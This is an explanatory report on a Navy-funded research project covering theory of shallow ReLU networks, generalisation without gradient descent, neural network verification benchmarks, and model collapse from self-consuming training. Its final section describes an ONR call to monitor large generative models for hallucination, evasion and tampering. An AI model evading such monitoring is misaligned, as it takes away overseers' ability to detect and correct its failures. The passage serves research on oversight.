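Penalising the sum of the bends' sizes, rather than the sum of their squares, favours few active units. With squares, splitting one bend of size 4 into four of size 1 would cut the penalty from 16 to 4, so the best fit would spread its bends over many units. With the plain sum, the penalty is 4 either way, so splitting doesn't reduce it. Parhi and Nowak show that with N examples and d inputs, some best fit needs at most N − d − 1 units, plus a linear function directly from input to output. For 100 examples with two inputs, that means at most 97 active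 units, even in a network with a million.

The rescaling argument is older than the grant. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) calls it folklore and mentions an exposition by Tibshirani, who extended it to multilayer networks with a simple pattern of connections.

With one input, the penalty is the total change of slope along the line, and a best fit is a linear spline, made of straight pieces that join at points that depend on the data. Statisticians have studied such splines since the 1970s. These splines adapt to functions that are jagged in one place and smooth in another. A cubic smoothing spline has a single setting for smoothness, and in Parhi and Nowak's example it either flattened the jagged part or followed the noise in the smooth part.

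When Tibshirani joined the project, Kish reported that it would quantify the advantages of deep networks over traditional approaches. Parhi and Nowak did this for shallow networks by comparing them with linear methods, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Linear methods include kernel methods, which predict from the labels of similar examples. For functions whose total bending is bounded, the network's mean squared error shrinks like N^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that rate. Linear methods can do no better than N^(−3/(d+3)). The last two columns of the table show how many times more data these rates require for a tenfold cut in error.

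| Inputs (d) | Network's rate | Best linear rate | Extra data, network | Extra data, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−4/5) | N^(−3/4) | 18 times | 22 times |
| 10 | N^(−13/23) | N^(−3/13) | 59 times | about 22,000 times |
| 100 | N^(−103/203) | N^(−3/103) | 94 times | about 2 × 10³⁴ times |

As d grows, the network's rate approaches N^(−1/2), while the linear rate approaches no improvement. As Parhi and Nowak conclude, this gap counts against lazy training as an account of real networks, because a lazily trained network is in effect a kernel method.

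The choice of function class favours networks, because it contains only functions that shallow networks can represent at a bounded penalty. The rates omit constants that depend on d and could be large. With one input, adaptive splines and wavelet methods match the network's rate, so the network has an advantage only over linear methods.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches the global minimum of the training objective, which gradient descent may not do. It covers only one hidden layer, and Parhi and Nowak call the deep case perhaps the most important open question. It also does not explain why exact fits generalise, because a network trained with a suitable penalty will not fit noisy labels exactly. Theories of training without a penalty often suggest that gradient descent favours stable minima, where the loss curves gently around the solution. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks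 Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) finds that these minima lack the protection against high dimension that weight decay provides.

### Networks found without gradient descent

Goldstein, another member of the Navy team, helped test whether generalisation depends on gradient descent. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight of a network at random between −1 and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training example correctly. They found that these networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained by SGD.

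The network had more than 10,000 weights, and the training sets contained 2 to 32 images from two classes. Larger sets were impractical, because random answers match 32 two-way labels only once in about four billion tries. The result was still surprising, because the network could also fit its training images while getting 10,000 test images wrong, yet random draws rarely produced such fits.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, according to which, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the weight space than those that generalise badly. If so, an optimiser that finds a fit is likely to find one that generalises well, because the architecture makes such fits more common. Tibshirani would then be right that something limits effective complexity, but the limit would not come mainly from the training algorithm.

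The team's slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe a weakness in the evidence. The team compared networks only within bands of similar training loss, after rescaling the weights. Without the bands, SGD would have done much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. For larger datasets, the team used other gradient-free searches, such as changing one weight at a time. The networks found this way also generalised, but the team acknowledges that this is not direct evidence for the volume hypothesis.

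Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity between SGD and guessing to poor starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are so large that the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network classifies its training images correctly. Gradients then almost vanish, and SGD stalls with the decision boundary close to the data. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks by each method on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD reached 83.6 per cent test accuracy, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Smaller weights didn't improve guessing, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications.

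These numbers suggest that both explanations are partly right. Guessed networks did far better than a coin flip, which only the architecture can explain, but SGD cut the error rate from about 17 per cent to under 4. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under guessing, whereas Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helped guessed networks too. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, so Peleg and Hein attribute its effect to the architecture. All these results come from very small training sets.

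In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices has to reproduce a simple hidden matrix from a few measurements. They proved that with tanh, sine or no nonlinearity, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights without looking at the data as width grows. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well in such problems, so this is the first case where it has been proved necessary. But guess and check improves with depth until it is perfect, at least for networks with no nonlinearity and suitably scaled weights.

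Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a positive result for ReLU networks, which the width theorem doesn't cover. They draw weights at random from all those with which a network of width W and depth D fits its n examples. If a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can produce the correct answers, the large one errs on a share of new inputs of at most about wdWD/n, apart from constants and logarithms. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways. For example, when a surplus unit has almost no effect on later layers, its incoming weights can take many values. These near-copies of the small network take up far more of the weight space than bad fits do.

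For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The guarantee can therefore apply to an overparameterised network. The guarantee is much weaker when labels are noisy. If a fixed share e of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error becomes roughly We, so at a width of 1,000 even one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound useless.

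Guess and check is impractical for large models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) put the chance of drawing a particular trained language model, a small one with 31 million weights, at 1 in 10^360,000,000. They instead estimate the volume of weight space around a trained network in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller volumes, as the hypothesis predicts, but they think its strongest form, in which training picks weights purely by prior probability and fit to the data, is probably false.

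A large volume doesn't guarantee good generalisation, however. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained some networks on 1 per cent of the MNIST digits and others on all 60,000. Both fitted the small set, but the networks trained on all the digits were much more accurate on test images. These networks occupied far smaller volumes in the small set's loss landscape, which would explain why training on little data never finds them. Adding data shrinks the volume of solutions that generalise poorly faster than the volume of those that generalise well. Volume thus helps predict which solution training will find, but how good that solution is depends on the data. In mid-2026, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, still described the experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

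Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once or a few times, and the models need not fit that text exactly. Dar and colleagues therefore don't treat the pretraining of these models as a standard case of the puzzle.

After pretraining, the choice of optimiser can matter little. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made thousands of small random changes to the weights of pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, kept the 50 versions that did best on a task, and combined their answers by vote. In most tests this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation, although part of the gain came from better formatting, and voting required 50 times as much computation per answer. The method depends on pretraining. In a small experiment on predicting curves, 1,000 random changes to an untrained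 network produced nothing useful, while some changes to a network pretrained on several kinds of curve gave good predictions.

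## Verifying and predicting what a trained network will do

A bound on average error doesn't rule out rare failures, which can matter most in safety-critical systems. Formal verification, which Moshe Vardi led for the project, aims to prove that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. The weights are fixed by then, so the proof doesn't depend on how training produced them.

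### Proving a property for every input

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Testing a thousand values of x would leave the gaps between them unchecked. Interval arithmetic, the method of proof that takes the least computation, works out a range for each unit. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between −0.5 and 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units reading the same x. For y to reach 1, the first unit would have to output 1 while the second output 0, and no x produces both.

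Splitting the range at x = 0.5 solves the problem. Below 0.5 the second unit is off, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. Above 0.5 both units are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The two cases together prove the property.

Only the second unit needed a split, because the first is on for every input in the set. A unit is undecided if it is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. With k undecided units there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30. The on/off patterns that occur correspond to the linear regions that SplineCam maps. If region borders move away from the training data late in training, as Humayun and colleagues observed, small neighbourhoods of the data should become easier to verify.

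Better bounds can reduce the number of splits. On this range, ReLU(x − 0.5) is never less than a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore y ≤ x − a(x − 0.5), and the right-hand side is at most 1 − a/2. A slope of 0 gives the same limit of 1 as interval arithmetic, but a slope of 1 gives 0.5 and proves the property without any splits. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem and drops each branch as soon as a bound proves the property there.

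No known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A fast general method would therefore also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding values that make a logical formula true. A question about a formula can be turned into a question about a network by using one ReLU unit for each clause and further units to rule out fractional inputs. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven.

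### How large a network verifiers can handle

An annual competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems, including these:

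| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

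α,β-CROWN came first. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The total is hard to interpret, because almost a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers and only 18 concern VGG16. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the easiest problems. There has certainly been progress on ACAS Xu, where some properties originally took days to check. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

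The transformers in the competition are far smaller than any language model in use. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the transformers classify only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. Competitors have to prove only that no change of up to 1/255 of the brightness scale in each pixel alters the classification.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Letting one pixel of an image vary leaves far fewer of VGG16's units undecided than letting every pixel vary. Difficulty also depends on how the weights express a function. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

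Designers can instead train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way. One of them classified 83.5 per cent of CIFAR10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 per cent stayed correct under any pixel changes of up to 2/255. A similar network classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be proved to stay correct under changes of up to 8/255. Even on these six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

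Verifiers can have bugs too. The 2026 competition organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They test for such errors partly with networks built from logical formulas whose answers they know in advance. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the result for a case very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

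Writing a competitive verifier has become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second, settling 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. AI can evidently speed up the engineering, but it doesn't remove the worst-case growth in the number of cases.

### What Vardi's group published

Little published work from this part of the project is easy to trace. The only paper by Vardi known to credit the award is *On Continuous Local BDD-Based Search for Hybrid SAT Solving* (Kyrillidis, Vardi and Zhang, 2020), which lists the grant number alongside other funding. It concerns satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a set of logical constraints, and does not verify neural networks.

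SAT solving is still relevant to network verification. The verifier NeuralSAT, for example, adapts a technique from SAT solvers that learns from each failed combination of choices to avoid trying similar ones. But Kyrillidis, Vardi and Zhang use local search, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Local search can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so for a network it would find counterexamples without being able to prove safety.

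Vardi also co-wrote *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, which the University of Toronto website lists among a colleague's publications. This paper is closer to ONR's request for better explanations, but it is unclear whether the award paid for it. The ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists several others by Vardi from 2020 to 2022, mostly on satisfiability and on building programs automatically from logical specifications, and the MURI may have funded some of these too. On the available evidence, the plan to analyse deep networks with formal methods produced much less than the project's work on geometry and statistics.

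### Choosing what to prove

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, emphasises that a proof is useful only if it proves the right property. It is easy to state that a program that sorts a list must output the same items in order, but nobody can similarly define which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. Researchers at NASA attribute this difficulty to the way engineers build networks, by training them on examples without any high-level specification.

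"Harmless behaviour" is harder still to define. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do with it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. There is no agreed formal definition of harmlessness, so even a verifier with unlimited computing power would have no agreed property to prove.

Most verification researchers therefore prove something narrower, usually that small changes to particular inputs don't change the output. These proofs provide no assurance about inputs unlike those examples.

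Others state the property for a whole system. A designer can require a drone to stay within a safe set of positions and speeds without defining what its camera should recognise. The proof then needs a model of the drone's motion. In the competition's quadrotor problems, that model is a small network trained to imitate the real equations, so a proof about it may not hold for a real quadrotor. Berkeley Learn Verify, a research programme at the University of California, proposes deriving assumptions about the environment that sensors can monitor, so that the system can detect when its guarantee no longer applies.

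A third response is to improve the language in which engineers write properties. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that verification increasingly depends on such work. Unlike the competition's old format, the version introduced in 2026 can express a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as "raising this input never lowers the output".

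The safeNLP problems come closest to testing for harmless behaviour. Their designers started with questions that people ask chatbots, including medical questions and questions about whether the chatbot is human. They varied each question with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and a language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the same, correct label to every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box containing a question's variants.

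Such a classifier could screen questions before they reach a chatbot. But a new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and the proof covers neither the language model that produces the numbers nor the chatbot's answers, where bad medical advice would appear.

### Predicting what happens when models train on their own output

The project had more success predicting what happens across a series of networks. Generative models produce images or text, much of which ends up on the internet, where developers collect data for the next models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when this cycle repeats. Baraniuk co-authored the paper, which acknowledges the MURI award by number. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a condition in which each generation of models is, on average, further from the real data than the last.

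In the simplest version, the team draws n numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws n numbers from the new curve, and repeats. In practice, developers often favour typical, good-looking outputs over unusual ones. To represent this sampling bias, the team multiplies the variance by a factor λ before each draw. With λ = 0.9, the average variance falls by a tenth per generation, to about 0.35 of the original after ten generations and about 0.005 after fifty.

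The team also proved that the variance eventually falls to zero without bias, even though each estimate is correct on average. The errors multiply, so one estimate that is 50 per cent too high and one that is 50 per cent too low leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. With large samples the decline is very slow. In one dimension, the typical variance halves about every 0.7n generations, which is about 7,000 generations with 10,000 samples. With λ = 0.9 it halves in fewer than seven. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect rapid collapse without bias, and only experiments could show what real image models would do.

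The team tested the image generator StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces. They also tested a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, on handwritten digits. They evaluated the models using Fréchet inception distance (FID), precision and recall. FID compares the distributions of real and generated images, and a higher value is worse. Precision measures quality as the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Recall measures diversity, or how much of the variety in the real images the model reproduces.

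| Training loop | Data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only the output of earlier models | FID rises and diversity falls; quality also falls unless sampling is biased |
| Synthetic augmentation | Synthetic data plus the same real data each time | A similar decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Synthetic data plus new real data each time | With enough real data, quality and diversity stop declining |

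In the fully synthetic loop, the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger with each generation, and the damage was clear by the fifth. Without sampling bias, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With bias, they stayed legible but lost almost all their variety in handwriting. As the bell-curve model predicts, sampling bias preserved quality but reduced diversity.

Fresh data changes the long-run result. Suppose half of each training set is new real data with variance 1 and the rest is synthetic, with λ = 0.9. Ignoring sampling error, the variance v settles where v = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9v, which gives 0.91. If only a tenth is real, it settles at 0.53. In the team's experiment with digits, one series of models began with 2,000 real images and another with 3,000, but both reached about the same FID, so the starting model had no lasting influence.

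Some synthetic data can help, because it carries information from real examples that earlier models were trained on. In the bell-curve simulations with biased sampling, adding synthetic data improved the result up to a threshold and then made it worse. The useful proportion of synthetic data shrank as the amount of real data grew.

The prediction was right about the direction of change and the importance of fresh data and sampling bias. It doesn't give how many generations it would take for a particular commercial model to deteriorate. The experiments also covered only images, although Baraniuk said in Rice University's *Breaking MAD* that other groups had found the same problem in language models.

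The original paper called decline inevitable when the real data is fixed, which is too strong if it means decline without limit. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), which shares several authors with that paper, distinguishes mitigation, where the error levels off above that of the first model, from prevention, where later models end up at least as good as the first. It credits other researchers with showing that mitigation is possible in the augmentation loop. The team knew of no earlier method that achieved prevention without outside information, such as a verifier that selects good synthetic examples.

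Selection is more promising than indiscriminate reuse, but it can introduce bias. Alemohammad and colleagues treat hand-picking good images as a form of sampling bias, which speeds up the loss of diversity. A selector therefore has to check for variety as well as quality.

A later paper, *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025), proposes filtering in a model's latent space, its compressed internal representation of images. Gao and Li (2025) study models that develop together in *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models*, and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) extends the problem to networks of models. These multi-model settings resemble the internet, where many models add to a shared pool of data, more closely than a single model training on its own output does.

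### From guarantees to monitoring

By 2025 the Office of Naval Research was approaching prediction differently. Its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025), which opened the competition that March, included Topic 14, "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI", with Pedja Neskovic as topic chief.

The 2019 call asked for provable guarantees and warned against relying on tests. In Topic 14, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) instead argued that people can sometimes judge a complex system, and predict what it will do, without understanding it in detail. Its example was that doctors can test the human brain for disorders without knowing exactly how it works. ONR wanted a comparable set of tests to show whether a model is likely to hallucinate, or present invented information as fact.

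In the topic, ONR proposed looking for patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany hallucination or evasion, and monitoring models continuously for tampering or declining performance. The topic also covers evaluation by other AI systems, by thousands of human volunteers, and by mixed teams. ONR saw a risk that human standards might hold back models whose solutions people can't understand, and that models that evaluate themselves might become an "AI Frankenstein".

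A medical test predicts illness because doctors have compared its results with what later happened to many patients, whose brains are broadly alike. The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers often replace their models, and a test that works on one may fail on the next. A good test would therefore need either a theory of which internal patterns persist from model to model or fresh validation on each model. ONR still wanted "principled, rigorous methods" and a new theory for analysing large models, but proof was no longer its main goal.

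Choosing which properties to verify also remains difficult. ONR lists reliability, robustness, trustworthiness, expertise and helpfulness, but calls its definitions tentative. A formal proof needs an exact statement of the property from the start, whereas people monitoring a network can begin with tentative definitions and refine them as failures appear.

Applications closed on 5 September 2025. The contracts database HigherGov (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program*, listed January 2026 as the expected month for choosing winners and 1 May 2026 as the expected start of the grants. Neither that listing nor ONR's competition page names a winner for Topic 14, and it is unclear whether ONR made an award.
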